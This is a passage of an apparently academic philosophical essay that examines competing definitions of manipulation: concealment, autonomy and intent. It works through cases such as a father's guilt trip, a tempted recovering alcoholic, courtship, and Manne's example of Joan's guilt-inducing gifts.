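*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* defends a demanding version of the hidden-influence view. The influence must be intentional, and its targets must not be conscious of it or able to become conscious of it easily by trying to work out what was affecting them. Ware (1981), in *The Concept of Manipulation*, had already tried to make sense of the many accusations of manipulation in politics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his version requires that the target doesn't know or doesn't understand how someone is influencing her. That would include a shopper who hears slow music but doesn't know that it keeps her browsing.

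The view explains why people feel *played* when they learn that someone has manipulated them. If a friend persuades you or a robber threatens you, you usually know at the time what is happening and can later say why you acted as you did. Manipulated people find out later, if at all, that they did not understand their own motives. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum think that this damages self-government because it can lead people to pursue ends they have not chosen and to act for reasons that are not really theirs. They conclude that even kind manipulation does some harm. If a bad habit you had fought all your life suddenly disappeared, you would be pleased but might also be confused and suspicious about what had changed you.

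*Autonomy and online manipulation* replies that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, and that only empirical tests could show whether manipulative technology makes people less autonomous. This is a fair objection to assuming that manipulation always reduces autonomy. It does not refute the definition, though, because an influence could be hidden and manipulative without reducing anyone's autonomy much.

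Klenk rejects the hidden-influence view but thinks it has an important theoretical advantage. Suppose an influence is open. If the target goes along willingly, it is hard to say what was wrong with the influence. If she goes along unwillingly, she isn't really acting for herself, and the influencer seems to have coerced her. Either way, the influence doesn't seem to count as manipulation. The hidden-influence view avoids this problem, because it allows that a manipulated person can go along willingly and still object that she did not know what was happening.

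This advantage may be smaller than Klenk suggests. People often give in reluctantly but freely, and Janice seems to do just that. She would rather go to New York, and nothing stops her from going. If such reluctant choices are common, manipulation can fall between willing agreement and coercion even when nothing is concealed.

### Temptation and propaganda in the open

Gorin, in *Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation*, gives a case in which the harm is obvious. It avoids a possible objection to Mike's case, that he isn't manipulating his daughter because he does her no harm. Two colleagues are competing for a promotion, and one of them is a recovering alcoholic. Her rival tries to make her relapse. He drinks in front of her, offers her drinks, describes the pleasures of drunkenness, and doesn't hide what he is trying to do. After a stressful event she has a drink, then several more. She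 begins to miss work, and her rival gets the promotion.

Gorin concludes that manipulation doesn't require deception, since the rival makes no false claims and his colleague knows his intentions. The case is equally a problem for the hidden-influence view. In one respect it is a better counterexample than the guilt trip, because Gorin stipulates that the rival hides nothing, while Mike might be trying to pass off his tactic as a simple expression of worry.

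Klenk takes another case from Vladimir Krstić and Chantelle Saville (2019), set in the Second World War. American soldiers will fight only if it is common knowledge among them that their comrades won't defect. Japanese propagandists announce that they will treat African American defectors well. They know that the African American soldiers won't believe the announcement, but they hope that the white soldiers won't realise this. Even white soldiers who aren't racist will suspect that some of their comrades are. The soldiers stop relying on one another, and the army withdraws its African American units.

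The propaganda works although the soldiers it names see through it. Klenk adds that the Americans understand that it appeals to racism. But this is a weaker counterexample than the temptation, because the scheme depends on some soldiers not knowing what others believe, even though the propagandists did not create that ignorance. It is also unclear whom the propagandists manipulated. Commanders who withdraw units because their troops no longer trust one another may be making a sound decision in a situation that the enemy has spoiled, and Barnhill would say that the enemy manipulated the situation rather than the people in it.

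### Coercion or bad reasons?

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum deny that the guilt trip or the case of the alcoholic is manipulation. In their view, a target who can't resist an open influence has been coerced, and one who could have resisted has simply acted for bad reasons. They compare both cases to one in which friends parade martinis in front of someone who loves martinis but ought not to drink. If she gives in after a struggle with herself, they think the choice was still hers. They think it would be manipulation if other friends secretly arranged for her to come across articles about the calories in alcohol, even though she would then make a better decision.

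The philosopher Radim Bělohrad also classifies open cases as coercion, but Cohen argues that this can't be right. Cohen's main example is open seduction. An unfaithful husband could escape blame by showing that the other woman had coerced him, but not by showing that she had seduced him openly. Drug companies send attractive representatives to charm doctors into prescribing their products. The doctors know why the representatives are there, and the charm often works anyway, but it would be absurd to say that a little flattering attention had coerced them.

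In another of Cohen's examples, a wife seduces her husband to keep him at home. He sees what she is doing and starts pretending that he needs to go out, so she will do it again. She sees through this but decides to carry on. They are manipulating each other openly, and it would be strange to say that each is coercing the other. Cohen also points out that knowing about an influence normally leaves people more in control. If open seduction were coercive, secret seduction should be even more so, and defenders of the concealment requirement could no longer count the secret cases as manipulation either.

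These arguments are convincing, but they only rule out coercion. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum can still reply that the doctors and the alcoholic acted for bad reasons. But that describes what the target did, and the charge of manipulation is about what the influencer did. The alcoholic had a bad reason to drink, but her rival also worked for weeks to make that reason as tempting as possible. If someone had tempted her secretly, she would also have drunk for a bad reason, and nobody would conclude from this that he hadn't manipulated her.

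People's complaints also provide some evidence that manipulation need not be concealed. Wood thinks that advertisers often manipulate people without deceiving them, and he finds this more appalling than reassuring. Jongepier and Klenk mention the irritation we feel when an advert is an obvious attempt to manipulate us. If manipulation were hidden by definition, Wood and the irritated customers would be misusing the word. Defenders of the concealment requirement can reply that ordinary speakers often use words loosely, but they too rely on ordinary speakers when they appeal to the feeling of being played.

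### Hidden but not manipulative

Concealment does not seem to be sufficient for manipulation either, since the unnoticed nurse in the operating theatre isn't manipulating anyone. Klenk mentions her only in a footnote, because defenders of the view usually present concealment as a necessary condition. They can also easily reply that the nurse isn't trying to hide anything.

Alan Strudler (2005) suggests a formula that would exclude the nurse for a different reason. In a passage the encyclopedia quotes, he says it is enough for manipulation to change a person's behaviour by a process that works only because that person doesn't know about it. The nurse's work would go just as well if you were watching, but the secretly posted articles might not work if the drinker knew why her friends had posted them.

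The formula still covers Barnhill's other case, in which a father drugs his daughter with ecstasy. He deliberately hides the drug, and presumably she wouldn't take it if she knew. Yet Barnhill doesn't count this as manipulation. If Barnhill is right about both fathers, concealment is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) makes the same general complaint, that the hidden-influence criterion risks both including too much and leaving out important forms of manipulation.

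### Seeing through the trick

Klenk has a further argument that doesn't depend on intuitions about guilt trips. A car salesman tries to play on a buyer's pride by asking her to imagine what her colleagues will think when they see her in the more expensive model, but she notices what he is doing. If manipulation has to be successfully hidden, then his act was not manipulative. Klenk thinks that whether it was manipulative should depend on what the salesman did, not on how alert the buyer was. A buyer might also see through the trick by luck, and it would be odd if a lucky guess could change whether the salesman's act was manipulative.

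An obvious reply is that "manipulate", like "deceive" and many other verbs, could apply only when the attempt succeeds. If you see through my lie, I have not deceived you, although I tried to and my conduct was just as bad. "Acting manipulatively" would then describe the attempt. Klenk has some sympathy with this distinction, but says that the hidden-influence view is supposed to be about what manipulators do, and that its defenders reject the weaker claim that manipulation is *attempted* hidden influence.

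That isn't quite fair to Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, who write that "it is the attempted covertness that is central to manipulation". They add that someone succeeds in manipulating a target only if the target is unaware of the manipulation. So they can say that the salesman acted manipulatively but failed to manipulate anyone, which seems a sensible description of what happened.

Klenk's moral objection is less persuasive. He argues that if targets can prevent manipulation by uncovering it, they plausibly have an obligation to do so, which would make victims partly at fault. But people can prevent many burglaries by buying better locks, and we don't usually blame them for being burgled. His practical worry is more serious. Governments may find it easier to educate the public than to restrain companies, and the hidden-influence view seems to imply that enough education would abolish manipulation.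 The view's defenders don't recommend relying on education, however. They say that telling people they are targets is not enough, since people would also need to know who is influencing them, how and why. They also want limits on the collection of personal data.

The remaining argument rests on the difference between a lie and a guilt trip. A lie no longer works as a lie once you see through it, so we can easily accept that you were not deceived. But Mike's guilt trip can work exactly as he planned even if Janice sees through it. In that case, the hidden-influence view implies that he failed to manipulate her, although he got what he wanted in the way he intended.

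### Weaker kinds of concealment

Defenders can try to handle such cases by requiring less concealment. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum suspect that people who seem to guilt-trip others openly are usually trying to hide their strategy and doing it badly. This is plausible for many parents. It would make Mike's behaviour manipulative, even if Janice was too perceptive for him to have manipulated her. But the alcoholic's rival is an exception, since he isn't trying to hide anything.

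*Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising* (2024) weakens the concealment requirement in another way. On its definition, a manipulator either intends some aspect of the influence to stay hidden or disregards whether it does. This covers advertisers who care only about sales and never think about what their customers notice. The definition takes the idea of carelessness from Klenk but applies it to concealment instead of the target's reasons. Some aspect must still remain hidden, so the definition doesn't cover the case of the alcoholic. It may also be too broad, because the man who puts on cologne before a date wants to have an effect and probably doesn't care whether his date notices how the scent works on her.

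Concealment could also be a matter of degree. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) defines covertness as the degree to which someone is unaware of how an AI system is trying to change her behaviour, beliefs or preferences. The paper says covertness matters because people can't consent to an influence they don't know about and may fail to resist it. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum also consider whether influences are more manipulative the less we understand them. On such a view, an open guilt trip would be only faintly manipulative, if at all. But Janice is aware of her father's tactic, and she still neither consents to it nor manages to resist it.

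Jongepier and Klenk mention a subtler option, which is to distinguish two ways of knowing that someone is manipulating you. You might know it in a detached way but lose sight of it when you are enthralled by your date or absorbed in a website. This could be true of the alcoholic as she takes the first drink. It is harder to believe of Janice, who has a whole weekend to think about what her father is doing. And if someone loses sight of the manipulation on her own, the influencer does not seem to have hidden anything.

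Bělohrad (2019) requires a manipulator to conceal her intentions rather than the influence itself. He claims that she "always projects intentions that differ from her real intentions". This fits Iago, who lets Othello see every hint he drops but poses as a friend. The encyclopedia suggests that hidden intentions might matter because people are less likely to ask themselves whether to resist an influence if they don't know its purpose. It then objects that the intentions behind nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips are often quite clear. When teenagers press a friend to smoke, he knows that they want him to smoke.

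According to Cohen, Bělohrad accepts that targets sometimes see through a manipulator's intentions, but thinks the important question is whether the manipulator could be "truly explicit" about them. This is a better test than it may seem, because many guilt trips depend on nobody stating the intention aloud, even when everyone knows it. If Mike said, "I am telling you how frightened we'll be in order to make you feel so guilty that you stay at home," Janice might well laugh, or get angry, and go to New York.

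Cohen replies that if the target already knows, it isn't clear why saying it aloud should make the difference. He also offers a case in which influence can still work when it is explicit. Doctors sometimes give patients placebos and tell them so, and there is growing evidence that this can still help. But a doctor who explains the treatment to a patient who then agrees to it doesn't seem to be manipulating him in the relevant sense. The alcoholic's rival is a better example. He could announce every morning that he wants her to relapse so that he can have her promotion, and on a bad enough day the drink on her desk would tempt her just as much.

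Gregory Whitfield (2020) requires only deniability. In his definition, which the encyclopedia quotes, a manipulator tries to make people want or do something other than what the manipulator thinks they want, using methods that "obscure and render deniable" the manipulator's intentions. The guilt trip fits this definition well. If Janice accuses Mike of trying to make her feel guilty, he can say that he was only telling her how he felt. Even if she is certain that this isn't the whole truth, she may be unable to prove it, and pressing the point would make her look unkind to a worried parent. Deniability can therefore make an influence harder to resist even when the target isn't fooled.

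Concealment does not seem to be necessary. The encyclopedia doubts that people must be able to plausibly deny their aims for their nagging or peer pressure to count as manipulation. A teenager who keeps begging for a phone, for example, can't deny that he wants it. Whitfield also requires the method to obscure the intention, and it is not clear that Mike obscures his if Janice can see exactly what he wants.

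### The sincere flatterer

Gorin rejects the view that all manipulation is deceptive, but he provides one of the best examples in its favour. At a company party, Carlos tells his boss, Lucinda, that her reorganisation of the distribution system was brilliant. He believes this, but he would have said it even if he had thought her work incompetent, because he has just had a bad performance review and wants her to like him. He knows she has heard the same praise from many others, and he doesn't expect her to give his opinion much weight.

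Lucinda ends up with no false belief about her work. Carlos misleads her only about why he is speaking to her. He wants the compliment to seem like a response to what she has done, and he must assume it wouldn't work if she knew he was only trying to win her favor. Gorin thinks this is both deceptive and manipulative.

To explain what Carlos does wrong, Gorin proposes a *transparency norm*, under which we should not hide our intentions from someone we are dealing with when those intentions are relevant to her own intentions or interests. People generally expect others to follow this norm, much as they expect them to speak truthfully and to the point, and manipulators like Carlos exploit this expectation. The norm need not apply everywhere. For example, a shopper who doesn't tell a shopkeeper why she wants a hammer isn't manipulating him (Cohen gives a similar example).

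The philosopher T. M. Scanlon (1998) defends a narrower rule, *Principle M*. Unless there is some special justification, it forbids getting people to do something they would otherwise not do by leading them to expect something in return that one does not intend to give, when one can foresee that they will lose significantly. For example, it forbids Irving from telling Tonya that he will help her start a business at home if she turns down the job in the other city, when he has no intention of helping and can foresee that she will lose a great deal by staying. Scanlon's reason is that people want to direct their efforts towards aims they have chosen, without others taking over their plans whenever it is convenient.

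Gorin thinks the principle is plausible but doubts that it isolates what is wrong with manipulation. Irving deceives Tonya about his intentions, gains at her expense and diverts her from her own aims. Someone could do any one of these things without the others. The principle also doesn't apply to Carlos, who promises Lucinda nothing and causes her no significant loss, or to Mike, if he really will be afraid. The transparency norm is broader and covers Carlos, so it is a better basis for a concealment condition.

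Even so, Carlos's case doesn't show that concealment is what makes flattery manipulative. He would have praised Lucinda whatever he thought of her work, so he is also indifferent to whether she deserves the praise. Suppose instead that he would never praise work he didn't admire, but still speaks up only because he wants her to like him, and hides that motive as before. Many people would find this Carlos a little calculating but hesitate to call him manipulative. If that is right, concealment without indifference isn't enough to make flattery manipulative, even in the example that best supports the concealment view.

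### Concealment without deception

Klenk thinks the hidden-influence view implies that all manipulation involves deception in a broad sense, since a manipulator who hides his aims or methods misleads the target about them. Bělohrad argues for the same conclusion on the grounds that manipulators are never open about their real intentions, which gives the target a false belief about what they are thinking and so amounts to deceiving her.

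Cohen rejects both steps. His open cases count against the first. He answers the second by arguing that withholding information from someone deceives her only if she has a right to expect it. We have no general duty to tell people our intentions, and he thinks such a duty would leave us with too little privacy.

Cohen illustrates this with Nicole, whose neighbour Isaac has had a stroke that left him with a minor disability, which makes him feel worthless. Nicole needs a shelf and is about to buy one when she remembers that Isaac used to be proud of his carpentry. She also knows that he is fond of her. She tells him she needs a shelf and starts to say that she remembers his carpentry, but he offers to take the measurements before she can finish. Isaac thinks she came for help, but she came to help him. Cohen says she manipulated Isaac by appealing to his vanity and his fondness for her, but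 did not deceive him, because what she said was true and neighbours don't owe each other an account of their kinder motives.

Some readers will think that Nicole deceived Isaac, though in a way hardly anyone would object to. She expected him to form a false belief about her purpose, and her plan depended on it. Others may doubt that such a considerate request is manipulation at all. But if Cohen has described the case correctly, it doesn't contradict Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's account. They treat deception as only one way of influencing people covertly, and Nicole's influence is covert.

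Cohen also denies that all deception is manipulation. Besides the grumpy man who lied to avoid a conversation, he describes Larry, who invents believable stories because he enjoys it and doesn't care how they affect his listeners. Cohen thinks Larry deceives people but doesn't manipulate them, because he isn't trying to influence them. This is a problem for Krstić and Saville, who define deception as purposeful covert manipulation. They could reply that Larry is telling stories rather than deceiving anyone, because he has no wish to be believed.

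## Courtship: Buss on manipulation and self-government

In *Valuing Autonomy and Respecting Persons* (2005), the philosopher Sarah Buss uses courtship to question a common view of why manipulation is wrong. Tillman (2025), in *Love and Other Emotions Across Time*, quotes her description of courtship, which includes feigned indifference, moonlit walks and carefully chosen music and poetry. Buss admits that nobody can prove that seduction is essential to many good lives. But she finds it very plausible that most mutual love depends on some deception about the suitor's intentions and what he is really like, and on some manipulation to make the other person love him back.

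Buss questions the view that manipulation is wrong because it fails to respect people's autonomy. Sunstein (2025) gives a recent version of this view in *Evaluating Manipulation*, arguing that manipulation, like lying, deprives people of agency and insults their dignity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, to be autonomous is to govern oneself, guided by considerations and desires that are in some sense one's own. Buss thinks that our obligations not to manipulate or deceive one another have "relatively little to do with the value of autonomy".

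### Governing oneself without the facts

Buss is mainly interested in when and why manipulation is wrong, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does not include her in its survey of definitions. Gorin quotes the remark of hers that comes closest to a definition, that manipulation can prevent someone from "governing herself with an accurate understanding of her situation". The word "can" means that this describes only what manipulation sometimes does. Even without "can", it would not work as a definition, since an honest mistake can have the same effect, and the alcoholic whose rival openly tempted her understood her situation well.

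Buss's remark covers both hidden influence and hidden reasons, and it doesn't imply that manipulation always involves either. It may seem to support the hidden-influence view because a suitor's intentions are part of the courted person's situation. If he feigns indifference, she misunderstands her situation, even if everything he tells her is true. Gorin uses the remark in this way to explain what is deceptive about Carlos's flattery. But the courted person's situation also includes the suitor's debts, which are not a fact about how he is influencing her.

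It also seems to help her opponents. If manipulation interferes with how people govern themselves, it is odd to say that its wrongness has little to do with autonomy. Buss needs to distinguish self-government from self-government with good information. *Much Ado About Truth* (Martin and Strudler 2012) illustrates the distinction with Columbus, who made his own decision to sail west even though he wrongly believed he might reach India.

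### The person still chooses

Buss first argues that manipulation usually relies on the target making a choice, rather than taking that choice away. A suitor who wants to be loved has no use for a partner who has no say in the matter. Martin and Strudler reconstruct the argument roughly as follows. People act autonomously if they make the choice they see as justified in the circumstances. Deception doesn't prevent them from doing so, so it doesn't undermine autonomy, and if it is wrong, it must be wrong for some other reason.

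The Kantian philosopher Barbara Herman wrote that deception makes people act on desires that are not theirs "all the way down". According to Martin and Strudler, Buss takes this to mean that something outside the person caused the desires, and replies that this is true of nearly all desires. By that standard, nobody would love autonomously, since the person we love always helps to cause our love. Martin and Strudler agree that such a standard would be hopeless, but they doubt that Herman had it in mind.

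The premise about justified choice, at least as stated, seems to count too many choices as autonomous. Valerie sees handing over her money to an armed robber as justified in the circumstances, and she is right. If that is enough for autonomy, coercion doesn't undermine autonomy either. Buss could reply that the robber takes away the option of keeping both her money and her life, while a deceptive suitor takes away no options. This reply works less well for a suitor who threatens to make a scene if she leaves.

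Gorin reaches a similar conclusion by considering different theories of autonomy. On some theories, people act autonomously if they act on desires that they want to have. But a manipulator could use subliminal messages to make a woman want to slap her friend and also want to be the sort of person who wants this. Other theories also require her to approve of the process that gave her the desire. Gorin replies that a manipulator can influence her approval too. One could equally conclude that these theories are wrong, because they imply that the woman acts autonomously when she slaps her friend.

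In the second part of her argument, Buss considers the objection that even if manipulated people make their own choices, perhaps no autonomous person would rationally agree to be influenced in this way. She answers that such influence is pervasive in human life and "often quite benign and even valuable". Her main example is romantic love. Someone who insisted on complete candour from every admirer might never have a love affair, and it isn't obvious that her autonomy requires her to insist on it.

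This answer depends much more on "benign" than on "pervasive". Noggle agrees that ordinarily decent people often manipulate their friends and loved ones, but he considers this a large part of the wrong that people do to each other. You can also welcome a practice without welcoming every instance of it, just as you can be glad that people flirt and still object to someone who flirts with you to get your savings.

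### Two suitors

Suppose Clara wants children and is looking for someone to have them with. Simon has decided never to have any. He knows what Clara wants, so he changes the subject whenever children come up and lets her assume he wants them too. Felix hides nothing of this kind, but he pretends not to notice her at a party, finds out which songs she likes, and suggests a walk by the river at dusk. In separate versions of the story, each man gets Clara to fall in love with him.

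In both versions Clara makes her own choice and sees it as justified, so the first part of Buss's argument applies equally to both men. The second part separates them, because Clara could reasonably welcome a courtship like Felix's but not one like Simon's. Buss can therefore condemn Simon, but she has to explain what he does wrong without saying that he undermines Clara's autonomy.

One possible explanation is that Simon fails to respect Clara as a person. In *Appearing Respectful*, an earlier article about manners, Buss says that experts on manners have a message similar to that of moral philosophers, who keep reminding us that persons are ends in themselves and that we must acknowledge them as such. A host who ignores a guest all evening is disrespectful even though he leaves her as free as before. In the same way, Simon could be treating Clara as if her hopes didn't count, whether or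 not he interferes with her power to choose. But this explanation doesn't establish how much suitors have to disclose, and Clara's own complaint would probably be more specific, namely that Simon let her plan her life around something false.

Other writers also look beyond autonomy. Greenspan thinks autonomy is less central to small-scale personal relationships, though it still sets important limits on them. According to the encyclopedia, she thinks that when manipulation is immoral, it violates the terms of the relationship. Simon and Clara are considering a life together, so those terms presumably include honesty about children. Gibert thinks wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some independent right. In an abstract on the German website Soziopolis, she says that people sometimes call these rights "autonomy rights", but they are rights against interference, not against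 being prevented from acting autonomously.

Felix's behaviour is also open to dispute. *Sexual liberalism and seduction* argues, partly from the value of autonomy, that some seduction is presumptively immoral even without force, fraud or taking advantage of someone's desperation. Eric Cave's *Unsavory Seduction and Manipulation* describes a possible example. A self-styled expert in "speed seduction" asks an uninterested waitress questions that bring back feelings of attraction. He then links those feelings to certain gestures, touches and objects so that he can use these to trigger the feelings again, without having to tell her anything false.

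Felix's music and river walk also work on Clara's feelings, so it is not enough to say that the seducer bypasses argument. Tillman suggests that ethical seduction engages desires and interests that the other person already has. It may strengthen good feelings they are out of touch with, or remove inhibitions that keep them from something they freely want. If Clara already likes Felix, the walk may only help her notice that she does. The waitress, by contrast, had shown no interest in the man. The distinction is sensible, but seducers are poorly placed to judge which inhibitions other people would be better off without.

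### A fuller notion of autonomy

Buss's critics can reply that autonomy involves more than making one's own choices. The encyclopedia points out that a false belief may leave your values and reasoning ability intact but make you less able to achieve your chosen ends. This is plausibly a loss of autonomy of some kind. Clara has chosen to have a family and reasons well about how to get one, but her plan will fail because of Simon. One could say something similar about pressure short of coercion.

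Martin and Strudler develop this reply using a story that Buss also discusses, Kierkegaard's *Diary of the Seducer*. Johannes gets Cordelia to fall in love with him by deceiving her about his feelings and their future, and then abandons her. According to Martin and Strudler, Buss thinks Cordelia's autonomy survives this. They disagree, because Cordelia sees her love as an expression of her deepest values, and only a man very different from Johannes could have fulfilled those values.

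To show that false beliefs can matter to autonomy, Martin and Strudler imagine that scientists have secretly put your brain in a vat and are feeding it experiences of an ordinary life. Every morning you choose pancakes for breakfast. Your beliefs fit together and you have no doubts about your choice, but there are no pancakes, and you have no mouth. They conclude that the deeper your mistake about the facts behind a choice, the less the choice expresses your autonomy. They make exceptions for mistakes that are your own fault and for reasonable gambles, so Columbus still chose autonomously. Neither exception applies to Cordelia. She also trusted Johannes to tell her the truth, and so left part of her decision to him.

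Some deception seems harmless, which is a difficulty for this account. Martin and Strudler give the example of a soldier who is coming home from Iraq and wants to surprise her husband. At her request, you invent a story to get him to the airport. He is mistaken about why he is going, and it isn't his fault. Yet Martin and Strudler deny that you violate his autonomy, because you are reasonably acting for his sake, you don't see yourself as correcting some defect in him, and he will share the good of the surprise, which requires deception.

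But these conditions are mostly about you. If your motives decide whether you violated the husband's autonomy, then you seem to differ from Johannes in how you treat the other person, not in that person's self-government. Buss holds a similar view. Martin and Strudler could instead emphasise that the husband would have been even keener to go to the airport if he had known the truth, whereas Cordelia would have stayed away from Johannes. This test also separates the two suitors, because Clara would probably forgive Felix for planning the walk so carefully but would not have chosen Simon if he had been honest about children.

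The test is less helpful with Martin and Strudler's own example of benign seduction, Beatrice and Benedick in Shakespeare's *Much Ado About Nothing*. Both claim to despise love, and their friends let each of them overhear a staged conversation about how desperately the other is in love. If Benedick had known that his friends were performing, his pride would probably have stopped him from going further. Martin and Strudler nevertheless think it would be silly to say that anyone's autonomy suffered, and suggest that deception may even have helped the two to trust each other. The lovers' contentment when they look back wouldn't show that their autonomy was respected. Simon might make Clara so attached to him that she eventually stops minding about the children, even if he hadn't respected her autonomy.

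The two sides agree that Johannes wrongs Cordelia and that her false beliefs are a large part of the reason. Their dispute over whether deception undermines autonomy has some practical importance, because medical ethicists often say that consent must be autonomous to be valid. If deception leaves autonomy intact, these ethicists need another reason for saying that a deceived patient has not validly consented.

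The encyclopedia adds another case that counts against the view that manipulation is wrong because it reduces autonomy. Tonya has freely decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into keeping to her decision. He is supporting her autonomous choice, but it would still have been better to help her another way. Defenders of the view can say that he temporarily reduces her autonomy to protect it in the long run. They can also deny that he does anything wrong.

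### If manipulation is often harmless

One can also reply to Buss by accepting that courtship often involves manipulation but denying that it is the wrongful kind. If an autonomous person would agree to Felix's methods, those methods don't threaten her autonomy, and autonomy can still explain what is wrong with Simon's. This is a good reply to Buss's second argument, but anyone who makes it concedes that calling something manipulation doesn't settle whether it is wrong.

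Someone who wants a moralised definition can't make that concession and has to say that Felix isn't manipulating Clara. This isn't absurd, since many people are reluctant to say that the man with the cologne manipulates his date. But Felix goes further. He hides his interest in Clara and picks the music for its effect on her, and she could naturally tease him later for manipulating her.

At the other extreme, the psychologist David Buss uses "manipulation" almost as a synonym for "influence". That makes it easy to say that manipulation is usually harmless, but the word no longer distinguishes Felix from someone who simply asks Clara to dinner. Cohen thinks that manipulation is not even typically bad, but he uses a narrower concept. *Manipulation and Respect for Persons* (Cohen 2025) also rejects the claim that manipulation necessarily shows disrespect, so on his view Felix could manipulate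 Clara and respect her at the same time.

If that is right, a definition of manipulation isn't mistaken just because it covers Felix's conduct. Gorin's reason-tracking view probably covers it, since moonlight has no bearing on whether Felix would make a good partner. The hidden-influence view may too, because he conceals his interest and perhaps his methods. His feigned indifference also seems to break Gorin's transparency norm, unless the norm doesn't apply to courtship. Defenders of these views can accept this, but they can't then argue that an influence is wrong merely because it fits their definition. To explain why Simon's conduct is worse than Felix's, they have to cite what Simon hid and how much it mattered to Clara.

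## Joan's gifts: is intent necessary?

*Non-Machiavellian Manipulation and the Opacity of Motive* (Kate Manne, 2014) describes Joan, who thinks her relatives don't pay her enough attention and sends them extravagant gifts, which make them feel guilty. Joan is less clear about what she wants from her relatives than Simon and Felix, who both know what effect they want to have on Clara. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Manne tells the story so that it seems plausible both that the gifts are a manipulative attempt to make the relatives feel guilty and that Joan does not consciously intend them to feel that way.

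If both are true, many definitions of manipulation are too narrow. Kligman and Culver's manipulator, for example, has a "primary intent" to apply pressure, and Joan is probably unaware that she is applying any. But "intent" can mean at least four things, and Joan has intent in at least one of these senses.

### What Joan does and doesn't intend

The weakest requirement is that the influencer intends *to influence* the target somehow. Joan meets it, since she sends the gifts on purpose and people who give presents normally hope to please someone. It would exclude a widow whose obvious loneliness makes her neighbours feel guilty, because she isn't trying to affect them.

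A stricter definition requires the influencer to intend *a particular response*. Manne's earlier workshop paper, *On Leaving Well Enough Alone* (2012), includes a condition like this to exclude people who are merely "messing with" others. Manne applies it to Rudinow's example of drivers bound for Pinsk. She thinks we are less likely to call the man at the fork manipulative if he doesn't care where they end up than if he wants them in Minsk. Joan may well want a particular response, such as a phone call, but she doesn't consciously want to make anyone feel guilty.

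On Noggle's account, the influencer must also intend *that the response be faulty*. Joan would lack this intention even if she secretly wanted her relatives to feel guilty, because she thinks they neglect her and so would presumably think they ought to feel guilty. Manne's 2012 paper gives another reason to doubt this requirement. Amélie, the heroine of a French film, secretly arranges a love affair between two people to make them happy. Manne finds this manipulative, though Amélie doesn't seem to want them to feel anything she considers inappropriate.

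Finally, manipulation might require the influencer to *know that she is manipulating* someone, as Iago does and Joan doesn't. This would be a strange requirement, because it would excuse anyone with a sufficiently flattering view of their own behaviour. Mike, who wanted his daughter to feel guilty about going to New York, could sincerely say that he was only being honest with her.

Klenk points out that Noggle's account leaves open whether people can have an aim without being aware of it at the time. The same question arises about the other aims. "Joan does not intend to make them feel guilty" could mean that she has no such aim, or that she has one and hasn't noticed.

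### Baron on recklessness

Marcia Baron's chapter in the same 2014 collection is about the *mens rea* ("guilty mind") of manipulation, a legal term for the state of mind that a crime requires. Baron thinks it is enough for a manipulator to aim at getting the other person to do what the manipulator wants, with "recklessness in the way that one goes about reaching that goal", even if the manipulator is unaware of having this aim. Gerald Harrison (2015), reviewing the collection, adds that on Baron's view the manipulator need only intend to influence someone, not to manipulate them.

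In criminal law, people usually count as reckless if they knowingly run a serious risk of causing harm without good reason. Suppose a builder throws rubble off a roof into an alley that he knows people use. He doesn't want to hit anyone. If a brick injures somebody, he has injured that person recklessly but not intentionally. If he hadn't realised that anyone used the alley but should have checked, he would only have been negligent, which the law generally treats as less serious.

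Joan could be reckless in a similar way. Suppose she notices that her nephew sounds embarrassed when he thanks her, and that he calls more often afterwards. She doesn't dwell on this and sends him a gold watch for his birthday. On Baron's account, she doesn't have to want him to feel guilty. It is enough that she wants the calls, even if she doesn't admit this to herself, and disregards the signs of why he is making them.

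If Joan has noticed nothing, she isn't reckless in the usual legal sense, because she doesn't know about the risk. Baron allows that a person can be unaware of her own aim, but that is different from being unaware of a risk. To cover this more oblivious Joan, Baron's account would need a looser sense of "reckless" that includes people who give no thought to a risk that is obvious to everyone else.

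It also matters what the manipulator is reckless about. A driver who wants his friend to hurry up starts to pull away while the friend still has one foot on the pavement. He is being reckless in trying to get his friend to do what he wants, but he isn't manipulating him.

One possible reply draws on the comparison with criminal law, where recklessness is only the mental part of a crime. Someone who recklessly starts a fire commits a different crime from the builder, though their states of mind are alike. Baron's formula could likewise describe the state of mind that is enough for manipulation when the method is of the right kind, such as a guilt trip. We would then still need to say which methods are of the right kind. Klenk, who draws on both Baron and Manne, instead says that the manipulator disregards whether the method reveals reasons.

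Baron requires some intention, but Allen Wood does not. According to Harrison, Wood defines manipulation by its effect on the target's freedom. It makes some of the target's options less attractive without removing them, and this can happen without a manipulator. On this view, Joan's state of mind doesn't matter, because her relatives find it harder to ignore her whatever she intends.

Harrison objects that being forced across the road by a barking dog is different from being forced across it by someone's threats. You may be equally unfree in both cases, but only the person can wrong you. Wood could reply that the two influences differ in how bad they are, not in kind. But hardly anyone would say the dog coerced you, and it seems just as odd to speak of manipulation when nobody is doing the manipulating. Barnhill leaves the matter open, saying that whether manipulation has to be intentional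 "depends upon who you ask".

### Going too far

Baron (2003), in *Manipulativeness*, had earlier described the character trait as the vice of going too far in steering others. She follows Aristotle, who thought that a virtue lies between two vices, as courage lies between cowardice and rashness. Going too far can mean influencing others too much, but it can also mean influencing the wrong people, or doing it in the wrong way, at the wrong time, or for the wrong ends. Joan may therefore be manipulative because of how she seeks her relatives' attention, even if she asks very little of them.

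This account doesn't require Joan to have a plan. It also suggests what pressure and trickery have in common, since both can be ways of going too far in steering people. But the encyclopedia objects that coercion can be one too. A mugger influences people too much, by the wrong means and for the wrong ends, but he isn't manipulating anyone, and neither is the friend who won't stop arguing. To exclude such cases, one could say that manipulative people go too far specifically by manipulating others, but then the account presupposes a definition of manipulation.

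The objection is not quite fair to Baron, who says her subject is the trait and not manipulation itself. It works better against anyone who hopes to turn her account into a definition. Manne's 2012 paper comes close to doing this by counting an act as manipulative only if it comes from a manipulative person, or from someone temporarily in a manipulative frame of mind, in which other people seem like playthings. A mugger may see people that way too, so the difficulty remains. The description also doesn't fit Joan very well, because a lonely woman who wants her family to call isn't obviously treating them as toys.

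### Manipulating while trying not to

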